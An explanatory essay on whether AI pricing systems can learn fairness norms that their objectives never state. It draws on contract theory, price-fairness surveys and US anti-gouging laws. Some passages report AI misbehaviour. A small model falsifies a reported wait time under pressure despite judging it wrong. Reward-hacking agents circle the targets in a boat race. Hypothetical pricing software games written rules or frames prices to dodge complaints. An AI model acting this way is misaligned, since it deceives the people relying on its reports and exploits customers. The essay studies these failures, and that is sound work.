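# Can AI Systems Learn Fairness Norms That Their Objectives Never State?

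## What a stated objective leaves out

Fairness norms in pricing are shared, mostly unwritten rules about what a seller may charge and when. They matter to AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people want, because a seller can let software set prices to meet a goal, such as profit, that leaves these norms out. Suppose the owner of a hardware shop has told its pricing software only to maximise profit. The morning after a heavy snowstorm, half the town needs a snow shovel. The shop charged $15 for one yesterday but would sell out at $20 today, so the software charges $20.

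The software has done well by the owner's stated standard, but most customers would probably object to the price rise. When Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler described the same rise to Canadian residents, 82 per cent called it unfair (*Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking*, 1986). The software may have excellent data on shovels and snow, but it lacks some things the owner knows about customers but never thought to include. They regard a storm as a bad reason for a higher price, they would probably have accepted the same $5 rise if the wholesale price had gone up by $5, and some of them will remember the increase.

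### Norms, sanctions and objectives

A norm is a shared classification of conduct as acceptable or not, which a community's members uphold through their reactions. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) uses two labels, "OK" and "not OK", and points out that norms include permissions as well as prohibitions, so letting people choose their own books is as much a norm as forbidding them to read blasphemous ones. Under this definition, a norm need not be wise, useful or written down. The examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) range from the ban on theft, which every legal code contains, to how close people may stand while talking. Standing distance is a tacit norm, one that people apply reliably but have not written down and often cannot fully state.

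A norm also differs from an individual's preference because it exists only in what a group of people will jointly accept or condemn. Every customer would prefer a cheaper shovel on any day of the year, and a customer who thinks $20 is outrageous may still pay it.

A sanction is a reaction that penalises a breach, such as a complaint, a boycott, exclusion or a fine. Many sanctions carry very little information. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and the withdrawal of cooperation, none of which explains the rule. A shopper who sees the new price and walks out without a word has sanctioned the shop, but the only sign of this in the software's data is a missing sale.

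An AI system's objective is the goal that its makers set in training or its users set in their instructions. It can be a reward, a profit target or a prompt (the written instruction someone gives a language model). In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that scores the results, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. A pricing program trained this way might charge $15 one day and $17 the next, with each day's profit as its only feedback.

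In pretraining, developers train a language model to predict what comes next in enormous quantities of text. Wrong predictions lead to small changes in the strengths of the model's internal connections, and over weeks or months it learns a great deal about whatever people write about. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers may give it examples to imitate, or they may reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the others, a method that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers of the main commercial systems combine human ratings with ratings from other AI models, and that both are based on specifications the developers have usually written themselves. With the right software, such a model can also work as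 an agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as ordering stock and setting prices, toward a goal.

In the shovel example, the reinforcement learner's training never included the word "gouging". A language model running the same shop under the same instruction was almost certainly trained on many complaints about gouging. The objective omits the norm in both cases, but only the reinforcement learner's entire training omits it too.

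### The missing terms of a contract

Lawyers and economists studied this problem for decades before anyone trained a robot with rewards. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied the results of that work to AI, and its argument has shaped much of the later research on machines and norms.

A complete contract between an employer and a worker would fix the worker's reward for every action in every situation that could arise, but nobody can write one. People fail to foresee some situations, and working out the right response to all the ones they do foresee would take more effort than it is worth. Courts could not verify some conduct. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to know more later or would rather let a judge fill it. Even a contract that looks finished has gaps. For example, a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas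 next Tuesday for $200 has no clause for a hurricane that wipes out the crop or for peas that arrive rotten.

Yet people sign such contracts every day, and the contracts usually work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to law and custom, which supply implied terms that bind both sides although neither wrote them down. A court will read these terms into the contract if a dispute reaches it, but most disputes don't, because both sides can guess what a court, or the neighbours, would say.

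Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a reward function is the same sort of contract. It assigns a value to each combination of situation and action, and its designers face the same limits. They cannot think of everything, engineering time costs money, and they do not know how to measure or teach some of what they care about. When OpenAI rewarded a program for points in a boat-racing video game, the program circled the targets that gave points and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such failures routine and "largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the point to language models, where a complete contract would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output.

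The machine lacks the law and custom that surround a human worker's contract. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, describes a robot that earns a reward for moving boxes from one side of a room to the other. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's version, the robot learns the job in an empty room, and when a vase of water later stands in its path, it goes straight through it. A human worker who is paid for each box, under a contract that doesn't mention vases, walks around it. She expects that if she broke the vase she would have to pay for it, lose her job, or get a reputation for clumsiness, and she would feel ashamed even without those consequences.

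If *R* is the stated reward for an action, the worker in effect maximises *R* − *C*, where *C* is the cost she expects from breaching unwritten terms. The robot maximises only *R*, so leaving vases out of *R* sets their value at zero rather than leaving it open for someone to settle later.

A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but the next obstacle will be something else. A penalty for any disturbance of the room would also penalise moving the boxes. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also describe a case in which the careful choice is wrong, because the boxes hold medical equipment that trauma patients need at once and nobody cares about vases. In another case, the vase is sacred, and the patients themselves believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Knowing what to do in each case takes common sense about what a particular community will punish. Hadfield-Menell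 and Hadfield advise against loading a community's norms into the machine one at a time, which they think is as hopeless as writing the complete contract. They want designers to build systems that can predict how a community will react and that count predicted condemnation against an action.

A shop assistant told to make money would still hesitate to mark the shovels up to $20, for much the same reason that the worker walks around the vase. A written rule would not stop pricing software from raising prices in just the right cases. If the rule forbids increases for two days after a storm, the software can raise prices when the forecast comes out, and during those two days the shop cannot pass on a supplier's increase, which most customers would have accepted. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) expect something similar in finance, with trading programs that follow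 the letter of the regulations but violate their spirit.

Contract economics offers a remedy that needs no norms. When an employer cannot specify everything, it can sometimes sell the worker the business, so that she bears every consequence of her choices. The equivalent for software is a much broader reward that covers the shop's fortunes over several years, including lost customers and bad press. Such a reward would help only so far as customers retaliate against unfair prices, and only if the software can connect poor trade in April with a shovel price in January. Kahneman and colleagues report that some economists see fairness rules as the terms of an implicit contract, which customers can enforce because firms that break them suffer in the long run. That view suggests a broader reward would be enough, but a shop beside a motorway, which sees most of its customers once, would learn from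 the same reward that gouging is profitable.

The 2018 argument's premise that a machine has no access to law and custom was true of the box robot and remains true of a program that sees only prices and sales. It is much less true of a language model, which has at least been trained on text about them. A further difficulty is that the norms and laws that fill the gaps in a contract have gaps of their own, as Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell stress in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They imagine an AI agent that runs an online retail business with little supervision, and they list norms it would meet, including those on pricing during shortages and natural disasters. A norm against gouging does not by itself settle whether $16 is too much for a shovel, or whether $20 is acceptable a week after the storm, so a system meant to follow the norm has to predict what people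 will decide.

### What it could mean to learn a norm

People use "learning a norm" for at least three different achievements, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

A system may be able to predict a community's judgement. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 555 combinations of a behaviour and a place, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. A group of 555 Americans had rated how appropriate each combination was from 0 to 9, and language models were asked to estimate the average rating. GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model of early 2025, came closer to the average than any of the 555 people did. Three later models did better than between 96 and 99 per cent of them. The comparison slightly favours the models, because the people gave their own opinions while the models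 were asked to estimate the group's. The models also made some odd mistakes, such as GPT-4.5's estimate of 2.7 for reading in church, which Americans rated 6.4. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that a system cannot learn unwritten norms from text, although none of the 555 combinations involved a price.

Predicting what people approve of is also different from predicting what they do. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asks a model separately whether it is right to report someone's misconduct, whether people do report it, and what the model itself would do. For the shop, the corresponding questions are whether customers would condemn the $20 shovel, whether other shops charge $20 after a storm, and what the software will charge.

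The answer to the last of these questions shows whether a system acts on a norm when it has something to lose by doing so. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared what several small open models judged right with what they did. In one scenario, a hospital administrator called Dana has to record the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 brings a bonus that pays for three jobs, including hers. The model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest entry when asked as an observer what Dana should do, but entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs when placed in her position. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, about one time in five it took the action it had judged wrong, and it did so less often when Reblitz-Richardson removed the pressure.

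Post-training seems to determine whether this gap appears. Meta and the research institute Ai2 each post-trained the same base model, Llama 3.1, and only Meta's version showed the gap. Letting a model reason about the stakes before it acted narrowed the gap, but in scenarios where obeying a written rule would hurt an absent third party, reasoning still made OLMo-3 more likely to follow the rule. This is a problem for pricing, where the fairness norm is often tacit and the only written instruction is to make money. These models are small, and larger ones may behave differently, but the finding is enough to show that a model's opinions are not a reliable guide to its conduct.

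An AI system may also need to learn an unfamiliar norm from a community's reactions. This requires normative competence, the ability to work out from a community's conduct and sanctions which norms it enforces, and to adapt to them. A high score on familiar norms cannot establish this ability, since the model may simply be recalling what it read in pretraining. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore places AI newcomers in simulated communities whose rules are arbitrary and invented. A pricing system needs this ability wherever local custom differs from the written record or has changed since the model's training ended.

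The hardware shop example shows how the three can occur separately. Software could accurately predict the customers' anger and charge $20 anyway. It could also leave the price at $15 because nobody had updated the demand figures, which would look like fairness to an outside observer.

A system could learn a fairness norm from several sources even if its objective never states it. Text is the broadest source, because people complain about prices, defend them and legislate about them in writing, and pretraining data includes much of that writing. In post-training, a developer's raters can mark down answers that recommend price gouging, or the developer can write a specification that requires the model to treat customers fairly. A pricing system can also learn directly from customers' reactions, in the form of lost sales, complaints and bad publicity, if its reward reflects them. Where AI agents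 deal with one another, they could learn from other agents' sanctions, such as a refusal to trade with an agent that has broken their rule.

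## Surveys of when people call a price rise unfair

The snow shovel question comes from telephone surveys that Kahneman and colleagues ran in Toronto and Vancouver between May 1984 and July 1985. They called randomly selected residents and interviewed equal numbers of women and men. Interviewers described something a firm had done, and respondents rated it completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The published figures merge the first two answers and the last two, so the 82 per cent who called the shovel price unfair include those who answered "very unfair". Most questions went to between 100 and 150 people, so their figures have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points.

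Many of the questions come in pairs that differ in one detail, and no respondent heard both halves of a pair. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1986) explain why in a companion paper, *Fairness and the Assumptions of Economics*, using the example of two prizes. Anyone would rather win a week in Paris plus a dollar than just the week in Paris. But if one group rated the first prize and another group rated the second, the scores would be the same, because the dollar matters only to people who compare the two. They call such a factor weak, however clear it is, and call a factor strong if it changes the judgments of people who have seen only one case. Customers usually see one price at a time, so a shop that wants to predict their anger needs to know the strong factors.

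### What the Canadians accepted and condemned

In the shovel question, respondents heard only about the snowstorm and the two prices. In the lettuce question, the seller's costs also rise. A transport mix-up causes a local shortage, and a grocer who paid 30 cents a head more than normal for the usual quantity charges customers 30 cents more. Only 21 per cent called this unfair. Goods are scarce and customers pay more in both stories, but the grocer's profit on each lettuce is unchanged, while the hardware store makes an extra $5 on each shovel.

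Sympathy for people in difficulty explains some of the anger about shovel prices. *Pricing under Fairness Concerns* (Eyster, Madarász and Michaillat, 2020) describes a 1995 study in which Maxwell asked 72 Florida students about price rises that followed a surge in demand. When hardship had caused the surge, 86 per cent objected, compared with 69 per cent when the surge was ordinary. The Canadian respondents also disapproved of price rises when nobody was in need. For example, 63 per cent called it unfair for a grocer with the only shipment of Red Delicious apples in town to mark them up by 25 per cent, even though other apples were plentiful. Most also objected to a popular restaurant adding $5 for a Saturday night reservation.

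In one survey question about rent, a landlord's costs have risen substantially and the landlord raises the rent to cover them, although the tenant lives on a fixed income and will have to move. Three-quarters of respondents accepted this. In another, a landlord learns that the tenant has taken a job close to the house and so will probably stay, and adds $40 a month to the planned increase. Of those asked, 91 per cent disapproved. Respondents cannot have been judging by the size of the harm, since losing a home is worse than paying an extra $40 a month. They objected to a landlord profiting from the tenant's weak position.

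### Dual entitlement

Kahneman and colleagues explain these answers with a principle they call dual entitlement. People judge a new price against a reference transaction, which is usually the last price the customer paid or the going rate, together with the profit the firm made at that price. They think customers are entitled to the reference price and the firm is entitled to its reference profit. When costs rise and both can't be kept, the firm may protect its profit by passing on the whole increase, but it may not raise the price just to increase its profit.

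The three researchers report in their companion paper that, contrary to their initial expectation, the public does not judge fairness by cost-plus pricing, under which a fair price is the unit cost plus a fixed markup. This simpler rule would fit the shovel, lettuce and rent cases equally well.

The two rules give different results when costs fall. Suppose a firm sells tables for $150 and the cost of making each one drops by $20. Cost-plus pricing requires a new price of $130. Dual entitlement requires no cut, because the firm gains without taking anything from its customers. The researchers collected 975 responses to this problem in Toronto, in versions that varied the seller (a factory, a carpenter working alone, a wholesaler or a furniture store) and the source of the saving (cheaper materials or a more efficient method). Depending on the version, between 13 and 40 per cent of respondents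 named a fair price of $130 or less, and between 35 and 63 per cent said that fairness required no change. The three researchers were specialists, yet they guessed wrong about a rule their respondents could apply over the telephone, which is good evidence that the norm is tacit. They concluded that nobody can work out the rules of fairness from economic principles or introspection.

Respondents were much more divided over whether a firm could keep its savings than over the rise in shovel prices. In the main survey, 47 per cent called it unfair for a factory that sold tables at $200 to keep all of a $20 saving on each one. When the saving was $40 and the factory cut its price by $20, only 21 per cent objected. The factory makes an extra $20 a table in both versions, so the objectors seem to have cared more about customers getting a share of the saving than about limiting the factory's profit.

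Eyster and colleagues review two later studies that support the same conclusion. Kalapurakal and colleagues (1991) told American business students about a department store that had raised the price of a rug from $200 to $220 when its cost rose by $20, after which the cost fell back. On a scale from −3 to +3, the students rated keeping the price at $220 at −0.4 and returning to $200 at +2.3. This is weaker evidence against dual entitlement than it appears, since the price had risen only because of the higher cost and customers may still have regarded $200 as the reference. Konow (2001) asked people about the $150 table with a $20 saving, and they put the fair price at $138. The Toronto averages had ranged from $140 to $146, so the two surveys' results differ less than their conclusions do. Dual entitlement describes price rises well, but it is less accurate about what people expect when a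 firm's costs fall.

The principle also depends on what counts as a cost. A grocer with several months' supply of peanut butter hears that the wholesale price has risen and immediately charges more for the jars already in the shop. In the survey, 79 per cent of respondents called this unfair. They apparently took the cost of a jar to be what the grocer had paid for it, whereas an economist would use the new price, which the grocer must pay to replace it. Respondents also thought it unfair for a landlord to raise the rent to make up for income lost elsewhere. But 62 per cent accepted higher rents in one of two otherwise identical apartment buildings when its foundation had been more expensive.

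### One price from two causes

A small calculation shows how all this escapes software that knows only profit. Suppose that on an ordinary day, at a price of *p* dollars, the hardware shop sells 100 − 4*p* shovels, and that each shovel costs it $5. Its profit is the margin on each shovel times the number sold:

(*p* − 5)(100 − 4*p*)

At a higher price, the shop earns more on each shovel but sells fewer. Its profit is highest at $15, where it sells 40 shovels and makes $400.

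After the storm, demand rises to 140 − 4*p*. The most profitable price is now $20, at which the shop sells 60 shovels and makes $900. At the old price of $15 it would sell 80 and make $800. The software raises the price to gain the extra $100.

Now suppose there is no storm, but the supplier's price goes up from $5 to $15. Demand is back at 100 − 4*p*, the profit is (*p* − 15)(100 − 4*p*), and the best price is again $20. The shop sells 20 shovels and makes $100.

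In general, if demand is *a* − 4*p* and the unit cost is *c*, the best price is *a*/8 + *c*/2. An increase of 40 in *a* and an increase of $10 in *c* each add $5 to the price, but the public judges the two price rises differently. In the storm, the shop's margin grows from $10 to $15, and most people condemn the new price. When supplies cost more, the margin shrinks from $10 to $5, and the shop charges less than the $25 that dual entitlement would allow (a price at which it would sell no shovels).

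The software has the information to tell the two cases apart, in the supplier's invoices and the sales figures. But the difference affects its objective only if customers retaliate. The storm price brings in an extra $100 and an ordinary shovel sale earns $10, so the gain would be canceled by ten lost sales, or one for every six people who bought at $20.

Retaliation on that scale is plausible. In the main survey, 68 per cent of respondents said they would switch to a drugstore five minutes further away if the nearer one raised its prices while a competitor was temporarily closed. The telephone survey recorded only what people said they would do, but Kahneman and colleagues also ran a classroom experiment in which some students, chosen at random, received real money. The students could share $10 evenly with a stranger who had been fair to someone else, or $12 evenly with a stranger who had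 not. Of 161 students, 74 per cent chose to share with the fair stranger, which meant giving up a dollar.

Retaliation is still an unreliable substitute for the norm. If the shop has only 60 shovels, it sells out at $20, as in the opening example. At $15 it would make only $600 and send 20 customers away. The lower price would therefore cost the shop $300, and it would take 30 sales lost to retaliation to justify it. The shovel question doesn't mention stock, so respondents condemned the price without knowing how many shovels the store had.

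Human managers sometimes choose not to raise prices under the same pressure. During a petrol shortage on the American West Coast in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed fuel and kept its prices unchanged, although the government had neither imposed nor threatened price controls. Kahneman and colleagues cite the economic historians Olmstead and Rhode, who concluded from the company's confidential documents that its officers worried about looking unfair.

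### Why the norm is hard to write down

Dual entitlement can be stated in one sentence, so a designer might add it to the software's instructions. Legislators have tried something similar in laws against price gouging. The surveys suggest several ways such an instruction would go wrong.

The reference price can depend on how a seller describes it. In one pair of questions, a popular car is in short supply and customers must wait two months for delivery. When a dealer who has been charging the list price adds $200, 71 per cent of respondents call it unfair. When a dealer who has been selling at $200 below list starts charging the list price, only 42 per cent call it unfair. Both dealers raise the price by $200, but in the second case respondents could take either the discounted price or the list price as the reference, and some evidently chose the list price. Wages showed the same effect.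 A 10 per cent pay cut seemed unfair to 61 per cent of respondents, but only 20 per cent said the same about losing a customary 10 per cent bonus.

A shop could use this to get around the norm by listing its shovels at $20, selling them at a standing "discount" of $5, and withdrawing the discount whenever it snows. Kahneman and colleagues expected firms to frame their prices to appear fair, and a program rewarded for avoiding complaints might well learn to do the same.

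Who receives the money also affects whether people think a price is fair. In one question, a store that has been out of Cabbage Patch dolls for a month finds a single doll in a storeroom the week before Christmas and auctions it to the highest bidder. This seemed unfair to 74 per cent of respondents. When the interviewer added that the proceeds would go to the children's charity UNICEF, the figure fell to 21 per cent. The winning bidder may pay just as much, and a poorer family still goes without the doll, but the store no longer profits.

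Yet hardly anyone objects when a homeowner sells a house to the highest bidder. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people exempt goods with an active resale market, especially goods that hold their value, such as paintings and shares. Someone who pays a high price for a painting could resell it for a high price, so people don't see the buyer as having lost. The researchers drew this exemption from familiar examples, and it would be hard to apply to a collectable doll.

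The surveys give a programmer little help in setting a maximum markup. One question described a grocery chain that charged 5 per cent more in the one town where it had no competitor, although its costs and sales there were the same as elsewhere. Three-quarters of respondents called this unfair. Other respondents were told that the difference was 10 or 15 per cent, and their answers were not significantly different. The size of the increase may be one of the weak factors that people notice only when they compare cases.

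The norm also depends on a firm's costs, which customers rarely see and have to guess. Eyster and colleagues argue that people infer too little about costs from prices, so when a shop passes on a supplier's increase, customers attribute some of it to a higher markup and resent it. If that is right, shops that only pass on their costs will still receive some complaints about gouging, and a system that learns only from complaints will learn a distorted version of the norm. Eyster and colleagues add that researchers have hardly studied how people treat fixed costs, such as a shop's rent or the research behind a drug.

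### Other countries and later surveys

*Economics Indoctrination or Selection?* (Frey, Pommerehne and Gygi, 1993) reports a survey that put similar questions to households in Zurich and West Berlin in the late summer of 1987. The survey went to 1,800 households and drew 645 usable replies. About four-fifths of respondents thought it unfair to raise the price of a snow shovel from 30 to 40 francs or marks after a storm. Another question described a seller at a viewpoint that hikers can reach only on foot, who has 100 bottles of water a day and doubles the price on a hot day, and 85 per cent called this unfair. Among other respondents, who were also told that 200 hikers wanted the 100 bottles, 78 per cent called it unfair.

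There isn't enough water for everyone in that story, so Frey and colleagues also asked about other ways of sharing it out. First come, first served seemed fair to 76 per cent, distribution by the local authority to 42 per cent, the higher price to 27 per cent and a random method to 13 per cent. Their example of a random method, giving water to everybody whose surname began with a letter from A to M, may have lowered that last figure. Kahneman and colleagues had earlier asked Vancouver residents to rank three ways of selling scarce football tickets, and 68 per cent put the queue first, 28 per cent a lottery and 4 per cent an auction. An economist would rank them in the reverse order, since the auction gives the tickets to the people who will pay most and the queue wastes everybody's time.

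Only about two-fifths of the economics students whom Frey and colleagues surveyed objected to the higher price for shovels, and beginners on their first day of class were about as tolerant of it as students with two years of training. This tolerance seems to come more from who chooses to study economics than from the training itself. A developer who hired economics graduates to rate a model's answers about prices would therefore be teaching the model a minority's norm.

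For *Popular Attitudes Towards Free Markets*, Shiller, Boycko and Korobov conducted identical telephone interviews in Moscow and New York in May 1990, when the Soviet Union still existed. They found no difference between the two populations in the feeling that price rises may be unfair, despite their different political systems.

Results from China were more varied. In *A study of fairness judgments in China, Switzerland and Canada*, Gao (2009) asked 180 Chinese students, 180 other Chinese adults and 202 people in Switzerland fourteen of the Canadian questions. The table compares the percentage in each group who called an action unfair with the original Canadian figures.

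| What the firm did | Canada | Switzerland | China, non-students | China, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocer passed on a higher wholesale price | 21 | 12 | 10 | 11 |
| Shop charged more because of a storm | 82 | 71 | 47 | 42 |
| Landlord charged more because the tenant would stay | 91 | 92 | 63 | 80 |
| Store auctioned its last doll | 74 | 32 | 36 | 34 |
| Factory kept a saving on its tables | 47 | 23 | 30 | 43 |

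The Chinese versions of the storm question were about umbrellas in heavy rain. To check whether the umbrellas had caused the difference, Gao asked another 61 Chinese students about snow shovels, and 49 per cent called the price rise unfair.

Large majorities in every group thought it acceptable for a grocer to pass on a higher cost. Dual entitlement also bars sellers from profiting from a customer's need, but support for this rule was much weaker in the Chinese samples, which split roughly evenly on the storm question. Gao attributes this to culture. The doll auction results do not fit that explanation, because the Swiss tolerated the auction as readily as the Chinese did, and only the Canadians were less tolerant. Attitudes to auctions may have changed in the more than twenty years between the Canadian and Swiss surveys. The new samples were also haphazard, made up largely of train passengers,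 shoppers and students, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

*Price Gouging or Market Forces?* (Snir, Levy and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 904 Americans and 1,043 Israelis during the Covid-19 pandemic, in November and December 2020. It covered price rises of roughly 30 per cent on goods such as face masks, hand sanitiser and chicken. For each product, each respondent read that the price had risen because of higher demand, a supply shortage caused by lockdowns, or unknown reasons. Across all products, 56 per cent of Americans rejected a rise due to demand and 46 per cent rejected one due to supply. The Israeli figures were 82 and 68 per cent. In both countries, respondents rejected unexplained rises about as often as rises due to demand, so a shop with a good reason for a higher price would do well to state it.

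Respondents therefore still distinguished between cost and demand, but the gap was far smaller than the one between the Canadian shovels and lettuce. Two-thirds of Americans objected to a higher price for toilet paper even when factory closures had caused the shortage. The wording may be part of the reason. The 1986 grocer had definitely paid more for the lettuce, whereas respondents to the pandemic survey were told only that several factories had closed. Snir and colleagues acknowledge that some may have concluded that the shop was taking advantage. The Americans' answers also depended heavily on the product. Across the three versions, 68 per cent objected to a higher price for toilet paper and 40 per cent to a higher price for Dijon mustard. Israelis objected to a higher price for the mustard almost as much as for any other product.

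Judgements also depended on factors unrelated to cost or demand. Buccafusco, Hemel and Talley (2023), in *Price Gouging in a Pandemic*, found that people tolerated a moderate rise much more readily if they had first considered a large one. An apology or a public-minded reason, such as supporting furloughed staff, also made people more tolerant. *Is the Price Right?*, a survey experiment with 7,612 Canadian and American respondents, found that disapproval of price surges was still widespread, including in Canada, where the first surveys took place, but that it softened when people considered how higher prices can bring in more supply.

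This variation is a practical problem for a system that serves many countries. An instruction to follow "the" fairness norm would give the right answer about price rises for lettuce nearly everywhere, but it would not determine whether raising the price of an umbrella in Tianjin is fair.

### How a price becomes the reference

People judge a price rise against a reference price because that price is normal, whether or not it is just. Kahneman and colleagues suggested that people get used to any stable state of affairs until the alternatives no longer come readily to mind. A practice that people first consider unfair, such as charging more than the list price for a popular car, could therefore spread slowly until nobody minds it. Their surveys could not show this change because they recorded each respondent's opinion only once.

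Herz and Taubinsky tested the idea in *What Makes a Price Fair?*, using three laboratory experiments with 444 people in total. A proposer suggested how to split 100 chips, which the researchers later exchanged for money, and a responder accepted or refused the split. For the first fifteen rounds, some participants traded in a market where two proposers competed for one responder, which drove the proposers to give away most of the chips. For other participants, two responders competed for one proposer, who could keep most of the chips.

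Everyone then played fifteen rounds of the ultimatum game, in which one proposer faces one responder and both get nothing if the responder refuses. Before seeing each offer, responders stated the smallest number of chips they would accept. In the first round, people from the generous market demanded on average 36 per cent more than people from the stingy one. Both groups were now playing the same game, so only their experience could explain the difference. After fifteen rounds, about half of the gap remained.

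The other two experiments separated the effect of what people had seen from the effect of what they had earned. In one, proposers and responders swapped roles between the two stages. In the other, participants learned the average offers in both markets as well as their own results. Herz and Taubinsky estimate that observation accounts for 50 to 75 per cent of the overall effect and personal earnings for the rest. Customers may therefore adjust their idea of a fair price partly by watching what other people pay.

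The experimental rounds lasted minutes and involved chips rather than shovels, so these figures can't be used to estimate how quickly a shop's customers would get used to paying $20. They do suggest that a seller can change the norm as well as obey or break it. Herz and Taubinsky note that by posting a high price today, a firm may raise what its customers will willingly pay later. A pricing program that optimizes over a long enough period could learn this from sales data alone. It would then have an incentive to raise prices early and hold them there until customers stopped objecting.

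## Anti-gouging laws and the standards they leave to judges

Legislators have tried to write part of this norm down. New York's 1979 law is the earliest in Giberson's *List of State Anti-price Gouging Laws*, and most American states now have such a law. No federal statute deals with price gouging, so a buyer's protection depends on the state. The Congressional Research Service's *Gasoline Price Increases* (2026) compares the state laws. Some ban "unconscionable" or "excessive" prices in an emergency and leave the courts to decide which prices those are, while others set a maximum increase.

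### How six states word the rule

New York is in the first group. Its statute bans anyone from selling essential goods at an "unconscionably excessive" price when a storm, strike, war or similar event disrupts the market, but gives no figure. The Congressional Research Service describes this law as purely criminal, but the text on FindLaw provides for civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation or three times the seller's receipts for the goods, whichever is greater.

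California bans price increases of more than 10 per cent on a wide range of necessities, generally for 30 days after officials declare an emergency, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. Georgia allows no increase on the goods its governor names. In Alabama, a price 25 per cent or more above the area's average over the previous 30 days is prima facie evidence of gouging, enough to prove the case unless the seller rebuts it. Counsel Stack's *Determination of Unconscionable Price During a State of Emergency* (2026) gives the wording.

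The Congressional Research Service names Maine and Michigan as states where a seller can be liable without a declared emergency, though Maine still requires a different declaration. Michigan's consumer law applies at any time and bans prices "grossly in excess" of what others charge for similar goods. Maine Legislature's *Profiteering in necessities* applies only after the governor declares an "abnormal market disruption", which need not be a state of emergency. Courts then presume that a price is unconscionable if it is more than 15 per cent above the seller's old price plus any added cost.

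Much of what these laws say matches what people told the interviewers in Toronto and Vancouver. The price before the emergency is the reference price, and sellers can usually defend an increase by showing that their costs went up, as the grocer's did in the lettuce question. New York also accepts an increase that "preserves the margin of profit" the seller made before the disruption, which is close to the firm's right to its reference profit under dual entitlement.

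The laws match dual entitlement less well in the details. When the wholesale price of the $15 shovel rises from $5 to $15, dual entitlement would allow a price of $25. One clause of the Georgia statute, in the 2010 text of Justia's *Pricing practices during state of emergency*, allows the same price. Another clause allows the new cost plus the retailer's average markup percentage over the previous ten days, as does the state's current guidance, the Georgia Consumer Protection Division's *Price Gouging*. If the shop's average markup is the 200 per cent it makes on shovels, it may charge $45 and triple its profit on each one. New York's "margin of profit" could mean dollars or a percentage, so its law could permit either price.

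States also define cost differently. Iowa's regulation counts only the seller's actual costs for the actual product sold, plus a reasonable profit, which is consistent with the view of the Canadians who objected when the grocer marked up peanut butter already in stock. Maine's definition includes replacement costs, which would give the grocer a defence.

### How courts decide what is unconscionable

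In September 1985, Hurricane Gloria cut off electricity to much of Long Island, and a shop in Mineola sold about 100 portable generators at 4 to 67 per cent above its usual prices. The owner, Two Wheel Corp., argued that the law targeted extremely large increases and that the shop owed nothing to customers who had paid a few per cent extra. Chief Judge Wachtler rejected this argument in 1988, writing for New York's highest court. In his view, a "gross disparity" between the old and new prices is only a way of proving gouging. He defined gouging by the seller's use of the leverage that the emergency provides, "not some arbitrarily drawn line of excessiveness". Because the evidence indicated that the shop had used the same leverage for every increase, the court upheld refunds for everyone who had paid more than the base price.

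This fits the survey answers about the grocery chain, in which the size of the markup made little difference. Under California's rule, the shop could have kept the money from its 4 per cent increases.

The shop also argued that its freight charges had tripled, but Wachtler rejected this defence because the shop never showed how much the increase added to the cost of each generator. An honest shop with poor records could lose in the same way.

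Judges can read the same sales records in opposite ways. In early 2020, as Covid-19 spread, the wholesaler Quality King raised its prices for cans of Lysol disinfectant, and New York's attorney general sued. The trial judge compared prices across the whole range of Lysol products before and after the governor declared an emergency on 7 March, and found no unfair leverage and no gross disparity. Higgitt (2022), in *Matter of People v Quality King Distribs., Inc*, reversed that decision for the appeal court. He held that any single sale can break the law, and he compared what each customer paid before and after 26 February, when federal health officials warned the country to prepare. The drugstore chain CVS paid $62.40 a case on 26 February and $95.96 on 1 April. A small local customer's price rose from about $60 to $108.99.

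Higgitt sent the case back to the trial court to consider Quality King's costs, among other things. The case settled for $100,000 in May 2023, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *Distributor of Lysol products pays $100K for price gouging during pandemic* (2023).

The courts in these two cases had to settle several questions that the statute leaves open. Both found that the goods were "vital and necessary". One of the Long Island customers needed a generator to run a nebulizer for her asthmatic son. Quality King disputed whether Lysol did much against the virus, but Higgitt thought it enough that shoppers at the time had good reason to believe it did. The courts also had to decide when the disruption began, which earlier price to use for comparison, and whether the seller had raised the price because customers were desperate. Quality King argued that these open questions made the law unconstitutionally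 vague. Higgitt acknowledged that the law contains no "quantitative metric" but held that an ordinary person could still understand what it prohibits.

His answer depends on the reader already knowing roughly what it means to take advantage of people. Pricing software told only to make a profit lacks that knowledge, and the statute would be of little use to it without the norm.

### Coding the law into the software

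A developer might avoid the problem by programming the numerical limits and leaving out the norm. The table applies each state's rule to the hardware shop after a snowstorm, assuming that the law covers shovels, that officials have made the necessary declaration, and that $15 was also the going rate in the area. The last column uses a stock of 60 shovels and the demand from the earlier calculation, 140 − 4*p* shovels at a price of *p* dollars.

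| State | Ceiling for the $15 shovel | Customers who want one at that price but find none |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | $15.00 | 20 |
| California | $16.50 | 14 |
| Maine | $17.25 | 11 |
| Alabama | just under $18.75 | 5 |
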